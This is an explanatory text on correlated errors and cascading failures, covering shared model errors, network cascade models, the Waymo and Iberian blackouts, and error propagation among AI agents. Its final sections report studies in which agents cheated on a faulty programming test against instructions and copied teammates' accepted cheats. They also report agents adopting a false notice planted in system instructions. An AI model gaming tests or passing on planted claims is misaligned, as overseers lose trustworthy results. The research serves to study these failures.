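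Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect only about three such questions, even if every model were wrong four times in five. A few of the 160 may have a mistake in the answer key, but hard questions are probably a common cause of the models' errors, much as hard geometry was for the students.

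Shared wrong answers also distort measured error rates. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. If the insurer audits its agents with a stronger model, it may therefore underestimate both the 1% error rates at the bottom of its fault tree and the errors that get past the checker.

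Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero when knowing about one model's errors tells you nothing about the other's. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

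If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both models accept 1% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, both accept 3.7%. The second model then misses 37% of the first one's errors instead of 10%.

Now suppose the insurer replaces both models with better ones that each accept only 5% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. About 2.6% of false claims get past both models, which is fewer than before, although the second model now misses just over half of the first one's errors. Better models can thus make the whole system safer while making the check less useful, and an analyst who keeps the old miss rate for the second model will overstate the improvement.

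Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. In one comparison, they used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and a model from another family may be less accurate. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

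Adding checkers helps less than one would expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, each has made a mistake. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for their shared errors. The insurer could ask its agents whether a policy covers a loss and, separately, whether it excludes the loss. But this test would miss an error that an agent and its checker both make consistently, such as reading the treatment date as the policy date and concluding that there is no cover. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and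 colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the written answers they examined.

These experiments used fixed questions and claims, which are tidier than insurance files. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written. The insurer can't use any number from these experiments as its own ρ, but given the results, zero would be a poor guess.

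### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and occasionally to ask a person to confirm that their choice was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets already congested. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

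Waymo's account omits the numbers of requests, people answering them and cars that stopped, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the queue. An invented example shows how it could have built up. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every four hours, and ten people can each answer 30 requests an hour. The cars send 200 requests an hour, the staff can handle 300, and about seven cars are waiting for an answer at any moment.

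In a blackout, each moving car requests help once an hour, so the fleet initially sends 800 requests an hour and the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so requests become less frequent as more cars stop. The queue stops growing when 300 cars are still moving, because the staff can answer 300 requests an hour. The other 500 cars wait an average of an hour and 40 minutes. A fourfold rise in requests per moving car has increased the number of waiting cars about seventyfold.

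Tests of one car at a time could not have revealed this, because the delay depends on how many cars request help at the same moment. A single car approaching a dark signal would have stopped, requested help if necessary, received a quick answer and driven on. Repeating the test 7,000 times would have produced an excellent success rate, as long as the staff had time to answer. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but those successes were weak evidence about an outage large enough to overwhelm the staff.

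A beta factor estimated from ordinary breakdowns would not have helped much either, because it describes how often several cars break down from a shared cause, and these cars could block a street while working as designed. To find the danger, the analyst would have had to include the staff on the map, with a limit on how many requests they could answer, and then ask what could make hundreds of cars need them at once.

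In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that poor management of the queue may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain, though he labels this speculation. He also noticed in images from that day that some of the driverless taxis were blocking others. If staff answered requests in the order they arrived, they could have cleared a car that was unable to move because the car in front was still waiting for its own answer.

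## Modelling how a failure spreads through a network

The beta factor covers a single cause that disables several parts at once. It leaves out failures that spread from one part to another, as when a stalled taxi blocks the taxi behind it. Analysts estimate how far these failures spread using simplified network models, in which *nodes* stand for the parts and links show which parts can affect one another. The models differ mainly in what makes a node fail.

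### Branching processes

A *branching process* ignores the layout of the network. Each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, and the average of that number is the *branching ratio*, *R*. One initial failure causes *R* more on average, those cause *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average size of a cascade, counting the initial failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

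An analyst worried about large failures also needs to know how likely a cascade is to exceed a certain size. The last column below gives the probability that one initial failure leads to at least 1,000 failures in total, under the assumption that the number of direct follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution, which is the usual choice for counts of independent and individually unlikely events.

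| Branching ratio | Average cascade size | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 in 660 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 40 |

When each failure causes one more on average (*R* = 1), every cascade eventually stops, but huge ones are common enough to make the average size infinite. When *R* is above 1, some cascades stop only when no parts are left to fail.

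When *R* is close to 1, an error of a few hundredths can make an estimate of cascade size useless. Suppose an analyst puts *R* at 0.95, give or take 0.03. The average cascade could then have from 12.5 to 50 failures, and the chance of a cascade reaching 1,000 failures could be from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With the same error around an *R* of 0.5, the average would range only from 1.9 to 2.1. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the analyst would have to trace the direct consequences of about 9,500 failures, and the system would have to stay the same while those failures accumulated.

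The insurer would face this problem if its agents used recent decisions as precedents, so that each wrong decision led on average to *R* more on the same day. The 39 wrong decisions in the independent estimate would then grow to 39/(1 − *R*). That is 780 a day if *R* is 0.95 and 1,300 if it is 0.97, so an error of 0.02 in *R* can change whether an average day counts as a large failure.

*R* also changes with conditions. Imagine a power grid where *R* is 0.5 on nine days in ten and 0.99 on the tenth, when the lines are nearly full. The average cascade has 11.8 failures (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100). An analyst who first averaged *R* over all the days would get 0.549 and predict an average of 2.2 failures.

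### Threshold contagion

In a branching process, one failed component can bring down another, however many healthy neighbours the second one has. But many real components can tolerate some failed neighbours. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts proposed a model of fads and rumours that allows for this, and researchers have since applied it to failures. As *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) describes it, each node has a threshold and switches state permanently when the share of its neighbours that have switched exceeds that threshold.

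Suppose that a bank fails when more than 18% of the banks that owe it money have defaulted. One default is then enough to make a bank with five borrowers fail (20%), but not a bank with six (about 17%). Watts called a node *vulnerable* if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. A small shock can spread across the network if the vulnerable nodes form a large connected cluster.

Watts's condition for this amounts to a branching ratio for vulnerable nodes. Let *pₖ* be the share of nodes with *k* links, *z* the average number of links and φ the threshold. Then

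*R* = Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*pₖ* / *z*, summed over all *k* up to 1/φ

A failure that travels along a random link reaches a node with *k* links with probability *k* × *pₖ*/*z*. If that node is vulnerable, it can pass the failure to its other *k* − 1 neighbours. In a very large random network, a single failure has some chance of starting a network-wide cascade if this ratio is above 1, and practically none if it is below 1, as *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) proves for a more general version. With a threshold of 18%, the formula gives:

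| Average links per node | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 0.98 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

Adding links at first makes network-wide cascades possible by giving failures more routes to spread. Once there are nearly six links per node, adding more prevents these cascades, because one failed node is too small a share of most nodes' neighbours to make them fail too. An analyst therefore can't assume that a more connected network is more dangerous.

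The boundary is less sharp in practice. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes simulated networks of 10,000 nodes in which single failures occasionally spread through the whole network, although the theory ruled this out. The theory covers cascades that stay within one cluster of vulnerable nodes, but in a finite network a cascade can reach another cluster through a node with two or more failed neighbours. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that large cascades also occur in a wider range of networks when thresholds differ from node to node.

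### Redistribution of load

When a power line fails, other lines have to carry its load. Suppose three lines share a load equally, each carrying 60 megawatts (MW) with a limit of 80 MW. If one trips, the other two must carry 90 MW each, so they trip as well. If their limits were 100 MW, both would stay in service.

In 2002 Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, turned this idea into an algorithm for whole networks:

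1. Send one unit of traffic between every pair of nodes along the shortest path. A node's load, *L*, is the number of these paths that pass through it.
2. Give each node a capacity *C* = (1 + α)*L*, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load.
3. Remove one node and work out the new shortest paths.
4. Remove every node whose load now exceeds its capacity, and repeat until no node is overloaded.

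In simulations, the damage depended on how unequal the loads were and which node failed first. In networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links, removing a random node usually did little harm. Removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others when every node had 20% spare capacity. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than a fifth. In networks where every node had exactly three links, 5% spare capacity was enough to prevent cascades.

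An average over random failures can therefore look reassuring even when one node in a thousand could bring down most of the network. To estimate the yearly risk, the analyst needs the failure rates of those few nodes, because a rate averaged over all nodes could be badly wrong for them.

Overloads can also appear far from the original fault. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the same model to a map of the British high-voltage grid and found that losing one line overloaded distant ones. The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) calls a full mathematical description of these distant overloads an open challenge. Until one exists, the analyst has to recalculate the loads on the whole network for each initial failure.

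### Interdependent networks

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node in one network has a partner in the other, and each fails if its partner does. A node also fails if it is cut off from the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes cuts off others, whose partners then fail and cut off more nodes in the second network, and the failures continue back and forth between the two networks.

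Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links, and *P* the share of nodes still working at the end. For randomly connected networks, the equations are

One network: *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

Two interdependent networks: *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node still has a connection to the main body. With two networks it appears twice because a node and its partner must both be connected. With four links per node, the equations give:

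| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the initial damage increases, while the pair goes from 37% working to total collapse when that damage rises by one percentage point. The collapse may still look gradual as it happens. With 40% of nodes removed, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34% over successive rounds and appears to level off, but later drops to zero. Within a narrow range of initial damage, whether a network of limited size survives or collapses depends on chance.

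A few highly connected nodes, or hubs, help a single network survive random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so the hub fails when that node is cut off.

Real systems have such loops. When Superstorm Sandy hit the United States in 2012, power cuts made it harder to remove flood water, and fuel shortages delayed emergency vehicles and the restoration of power, according to Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*. But they found far more hypothetical models of failures spreading between infrastructure systems than documented cases. The equations also assume strict one-to-one dependence, which is too harsh when a control centre has batteries. However, *Robustness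 and resilience of complex networks* reports that a single network can also collapse abruptly under redistributed load if enough random nodes fail at once.

### How large blackouts are

Electricity grids are good for testing these models because governments keep records of blackouts. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, analysed 1,341 American blackouts from 2002 to 2018. Among the 448 largest, each affecting at least about 140,000 customers, the probability that a blackout affects more than *x* customers is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α), with α = 1.31 ± 0.08. Blackouts affecting over 1.4 million customers are therefore about a twentieth as common as those affecting over 140,000. This distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but still common enough to account for much of the total number of customers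 affected.

A branching process with *R* = 1 also has a heavy tail, but with α = 0.5, so cascades ten times as large are only about three times rarer. Any α of 1 or less implies an infinite average size. Nesti and colleagues note that simple fits to all the data give values in that range, while methods that focus on the largest blackouts give a finite average. The American record therefore doesn't match a grid at exactly *R* = 1. The comparison is somewhat inexact, however, because the model counts failed parts while the records count customers, and one failed line may cut off a village or a city.

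Before that study, the leading explanation for the heavy tail was *self-organised criticality*, in which a system drifts towards the critical point by itself. Rising demand uses up a grid's spare capacity until a blackout prompts engineers to add more, and these opposing pressures keep the grid close to the point where small faults can become large ones. The evidence comes mainly from simulations. One study showed that a simulated grid's fluctuations over time resemble those of a model known to organise itself. Nesti and colleagues reasonably consider this evidence indirect.

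They attribute the heavy tail in blackout sizes to the sizes of cities. The populations of American cities have a tail with α = 1.37 ± 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from the figure for blackouts. In their model, failing lines eventually split the grid into islands. If an island contains a big city but too few power stations, some customers lose power, and the size of the blackout depends mostly on the size of that city. When they gave all the cities in a simulation similar sizes, the heavy tail disappeared.

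They also simulated a year of hourly conditions on a model of the German grid. Between 90% and 98% of blackouts involved a single split, depending on how heavily the lines were loaded. A branching process builds large cascades from many small steps, so this result supports their mechanism, although the German model, with fewer than 600 nodes and fixed city sizes, was too small to reproduce the heavy tail. The matching exponents are weaker evidence because two unrelated quantities can have similar tails. A storm that brings down the lines into a large city would also be recorded as a large blackout, even without a cascade.

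What a grid operator should do depends partly on which explanation is right. If Nesti and colleagues are right, stronger lines make all large blackouts somewhat rarer but do not change how quickly their frequency falls with size. The researchers suggest that local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better investment.

### Electricity does not take the shortest path

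Motter and Lai also applied their algorithm to a map of the western American grid. Removing a single heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with 100% spare capacity. But electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. If line *b* trips, the new flow on line *a* is

new flow on *a* = old flow on *a* + *d* × old flow on *b*

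where *d* is the fraction of *b*'s flow that moves to *a*. If *b* was carrying 300 MW and *d* is 0.4, a line that was carrying 500 MW must now carry 620. Whether it trips depends on *d* and on its limit, and neither can be read from a map that shows only which nodes are linked. Nesti and colleagues therefore consider models borrowed from epidemics unsuitable for grids. They complain that the models simple enough to solve on paper leave out the physics, while studies of realistic grids rarely get beyond simulation.

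The formula comes from a common approximation that treats voltages as constant. The approximation works well enough for overloaded lines, but it can't represent a cascade caused by changes in voltage.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power from the grid in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by specialists from two operators unaffected by the blackout.

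The cause was excessive voltage. Grid voltage depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where more reactive power is produced than absorbed. Long high-voltage lines produce it, especially when they carry little current. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that day, so if one of them disconnected, the voltage at its neighbours would rise.

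The trouble began with two *oscillations*, in which power swung back and forth across the European grid. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switched in 11 more transmission lines. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Much of the account below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings.

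| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:21 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
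| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they reduced output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The protection system near Granada then disconnected a transformer. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. But the protection system measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where it was relatively higher. The plants behind that transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again.

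Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators switched them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the Granada trip. Automatic systems cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling, but this couldn't stop a blackout driven by high voltage. According to the final report, as reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. By one official measure this was not a violation, because only periods longer than 30 seconds count.

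The panel found no single root cause. It did not assign blame, which was the responsibility of national authorities. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor infractions, by early December 2026.

### Which models would have caught it

A model of overloaded lines would have been misleading. Reducing exports and switching in extra lines lightened the load on existing lines, which would have made the grid look safer in Motter and Lai's terms, but the lighter load helped to raise the voltage. The equations for interdependent networks would not have helped much either, because the causes the panel identified lay within the electricity system and did not include a collapse of its control network.

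Before the blackout of 28 April 2025, nobody had the data to estimate *R*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, although a branching process could describe the cascade afterwards. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the first blackout on the continental grid in which a series of generators disconnected as voltage rose. An *R* estimated from earlier line failures would have described a different process.

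Watts's model comes closest, because each plant had a voltage threshold and each disconnection pushed other plants towards theirs. But it counts failed neighbours, and in a grid the effect of each failure depends on the physics. Albustami and Taha combine thresholds with the physics. For every pair of plants, they calculate how much the loss of one would raise the voltage at the other's protection system, then divide that rise by the other plant's remaining margin. A plant trips when the fractions for the plants already lost add up to at least 1. For example, if a plant has a margin of 4 kV and the loss of two others would raise its voltage by 2.5 and 1.8 kV, the fractions add up to about 1.08, so the plant trips too.

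Tests compared the method with detailed simulations of four standard test grids. In the simulations, 55 of 185 possible disturbances made further plants trip within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with five harmless ones, and no plant that it classified as safe tripped within that second.

They then tried to reproduce the Iberian cascade on an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes, but the grid did not collapse in any of their first 57 simulations. In one of these, the voltage at the most exposed plant reached 1.0999996 times its nominal value, just below the 1.1 at which the plant would have tripped. After they changed the grid to resemble Spain's more closely, a fall in renewable output caused a cascade that cut the region off 4.1 seconds after the first trip. When they let the renewable plants regulate voltage, none of those plants tripped. When the method screened the same grid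 before the fall in output, it flagged the fall as dangerous, but it also flagged 45 of the 73 other disturbances on its list.

This is good evidence that a physical threshold model can detect the mechanism, although Albustami and Taha designed theirs after the blackout and have tested it only on simulations. The panel's simpler models, which left out changes over time, reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise at Granada.

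Spain's operators would also have needed data that they may not have had. When Albustami and Taha assumed that an operator could see only voltages on the main grid, the method could not be used to assess 98% of the plants. On three of the test grids, an uncertainty of one percentage point in the voltage at which plants trip removed nearly every guarantee of safety. The panel found that many real protection settings differed from the official requirements.

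Even with perfect data, the method shows only which disturbances would cause further trips. To turn that into a yearly probability, an analyst would also need to know how often each disturbance occurs and how often the grid is in a state where that disturbance would be dangerous. On 28 April, the grid reached such a state within about half an hour, partly because operators were dealing with a different problem.

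## Testing for cascades in deployed AI systems

In a power grid, physics determines how much the loss of one plant raises the voltage at another. No comparable law describes how strongly one AI agent's mistake affects the next agent, so researchers have to measure it.

An agent usually treats what it receives from another agent as fact. If the first agent in an insurer's chain misreads a date, the second does not check it, because the work was divided so that it wouldn't have to. The only reason given in the final refusal letter may then be that the policy does not apply. An auditor who started from the letter would suspect the second agent, even though it applied the rule correctly, and would have to read back through the agents' messages to find the wrong date.

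Searching later messages for the original mistake is therefore a poor way to trace it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. The refusal letter meets the second condition even though the date does not appear in it.

The usual test is to run the same task twice, planting an error at a chosen point in one run and keeping everything else the same. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that the run without the planted error only has to show what the agents would have done anyway, so it need not be correct. Because agents can give different answers to the same task, testers also need some pairs of runs with no planted error in either, to see how much two runs differ by chance.

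The insurer could use this test to replace one guess in its event tree, that the checker misses a misread date 90% of the time. It could take 400 old claims, swap the policy date for the treatment date in the first agent's output, and count the wrong refusals that get past the checker. If 360 do, the estimate is 90%, give or take three percentage points. But the test starts with a planted error, so it doesn't measure how often the first agent misreads a new form.

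### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted an error in six widely used software frameworks for connecting agents, with three or four agents in each. Two frameworks pass work along a chain, two route it through a central agent, and two let all the agents read a shared conversation. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run. In the sixth, a chain, an average of 89% of agents adopted it. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

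The rates are so high partly because the researchers wrote the notice into the first agent's system instructions, which a model is trained to follow. When they put a false claim in an ordinary message instead, it usually reached the final result in 12% of runs or fewer, and often in none, although one combination of framework and task reached 47%. A misread date would also arrive in an ordinary message, but as a fact that the second agent needs for its decision, so neither set of rates can be applied directly to the insurer.

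Where an error started mattered as much as it did in Motter and Lai's networks. In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached all agents, while one planted in a worker agent reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

The researchers also delayed the correction and counted the rounds of contaminated work that had built up. The count rose from 1.0 with a correction at step 2 to 3.9 with one at step 6. They call this "consensus inertia", but the count would rise with delay in almost any system because there is more to undo. It doesn't measure whether the agents have become harder to correct.

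To describe the spread mathematically, Xie and colleagues borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one neighbour that already holds it, and let δ be the chance that an agent drops it. A rare claim should begin to grow if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, measures how densely the agents are connected. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. In a calibration experiment with such a group, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the left side was 1.48, about 59 times the right. This ratio plays much the same role as the branching ratio, but it is very unstable when agents hardly ever drop a claim. If δ is wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 42 to 99.

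The rule also fails for chains. In a one-way chain ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth, yet the claim reached 92% of the agents in a chain of five. The rule describes sustained growth, which requires loops, but an error can pass once from one end of a chain to the other without them. The insurer's agents form a chain, so an analyst who relied on the rule would conclude that they can't have a cascade. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

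### Seventeen times the errors?

A much-quoted figure for how badly teams of agents amplify errors comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied correlated errors. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and a planning game. They gave the single agents and the teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and planted no errors. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations.

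In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with one another. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator checks the agents' work. A *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and direct links between agents.

| Arrangement | Average share of tasks failed | Compared with a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
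|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63% | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 52% | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 54% | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 55% | 1.0 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the length of the agents' logs, how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply an even lower ratio for three of the four kinds of team. An insurer that multiplied a 1% error rate by 17.2 would greatly overestimate the failure rate. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure on its own had no statistically significant relationship with success.

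The results by task are more useful. Adding a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63% in financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time. In the planning game, where each step depended on the one before, it cut the success rate from 57% to 28%. Teams whose agents checked one another made 23% fewer factual errors on average, but the extra links between agents also caused failures. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator alone and 12.4% in the hybrid teams. An analyst therefore can't measure the effect of adding a checker on one kind of work and assume it will be the same on another.

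### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can copy behaviour as well as false statements. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid measured how many agents cheated across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

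Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats shown, the first one raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Many of these agents were vulnerable in the sense of Watts's model, because a single failed neighbour could make them fail too.

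Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Luna's cheating rate when no cheat was in view also varied widely, from 7% to 44%. Vaid traced much of this variation to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it, so a small change in wording raised the component's failure rate more than sevenfold.

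Catching cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In the insurer's fault tree, an error does no further harm once the checker has caught it. That assumption fails if other agents can still read the rejected work. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, but that they also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats.

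In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to do either. On the first of two problems, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

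Only some of this cheating spread from agent to agent. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, so most of the initial 11% probably began cheating without copying it. A separate experiment suggests a reason, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. The faulty test was a shared cause that pushed many agents towards cheating at once, and copying added to it. A branching ratio calculated from the growth in cheating would mix the two effects.

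On the second problem, with the same model and the same kind of network, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An analyst who tested only one of the two problems would have reported either a cascade growing by about 40% a round or no cascade, depending on which one they chose.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The tasks were all programming problems. Reid and colleagues observe that errors in software tend to surface quickly because programs can check the output, while work such as law needs a qualified person to judge it. A bad precedent in claims handling might therefore circulate longer before anyone noticed.

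### Predicting spread from one agent at a time

Testing every workflow as a whole is expensive, and the results may not survive a change in the workflow. It would be cheaper to test each agent separately and calculate what the team will do. The best evidence that this can work comes from REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), the method that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026. It has three steps:

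1. Run each question with and without a planted error. A separate language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed in four respects: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task.
2. For each agent, estimate how changes in the messages it receives combine into a change in its input, and how a change in its input becomes a change in its output.
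3. For a new question, measure only the change at the point where the error enters. Then go through the workflow in order, using each agent's predicted output to predict the next agent's input.

With a single kind of error, the calculation for each agent is

change in output = *m* × (*a*₁ × change in message 1 + *a*₂ × change in message 2 + …)

where *m* is the agent's response and each *a* is the weight of one incoming message. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's output by 0.40. The second agent reads only that output, with a weight of 1 and a response of 0.9, so its own output changes by 0.36. The third agent reads the second's output with a weight of 1 and also glances at the first's with a weight of 0.3, so its input changes by 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. If its response is 0.5, the final answer changes by 0.24. Without the direct link to the first agent, it would have changed by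 0.18. The full method replaces each *m* and *a* with a small table of numbers, because a factual error in the input can lead to, say, irrelevant content in the output.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a vote, using questions that require facts from several documents. They compared predicted and measured effects across conditions that differed in factors such as the planted error and its entry point. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranked the conditions in the same order as the measured effects did, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. The figures below are averages over the three models.

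| Method | Rank correlation | Average error in predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for everything | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| One multiplier for each kind of error | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Direct regression from first change to last | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.23 |

REPA's correlation was almost the same for all three models (0.83 to 0.85) on questions that the researchers had not used to fit it. That is a strong result for a method that uses no data from the new run after the point of entry.

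The comparison with direct regression probably makes REPA look better than it should. For each workflow, the regression used the same numbers wherever the error entered, while REPA took the entry point into account. The entry point matters a great deal, since accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent that read the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent did. A regression fitted separately for each entry point would have been harder to beat. The model that scored the changes also received notes on what the researchers had planted, with an instruction not to treat them as evidence, so its scores were not fully blind.

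REPA's estimates were also useful for repairs. In another experiment, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents' work. Guessing the agent whose work had changed most was right 43% of the time. A related calculation, which first subtracted the changes inherited from earlier agents, was right 77% of the time. The insurer could use the same idea to decide where to add a check.

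### Why a good ranking is not a probability

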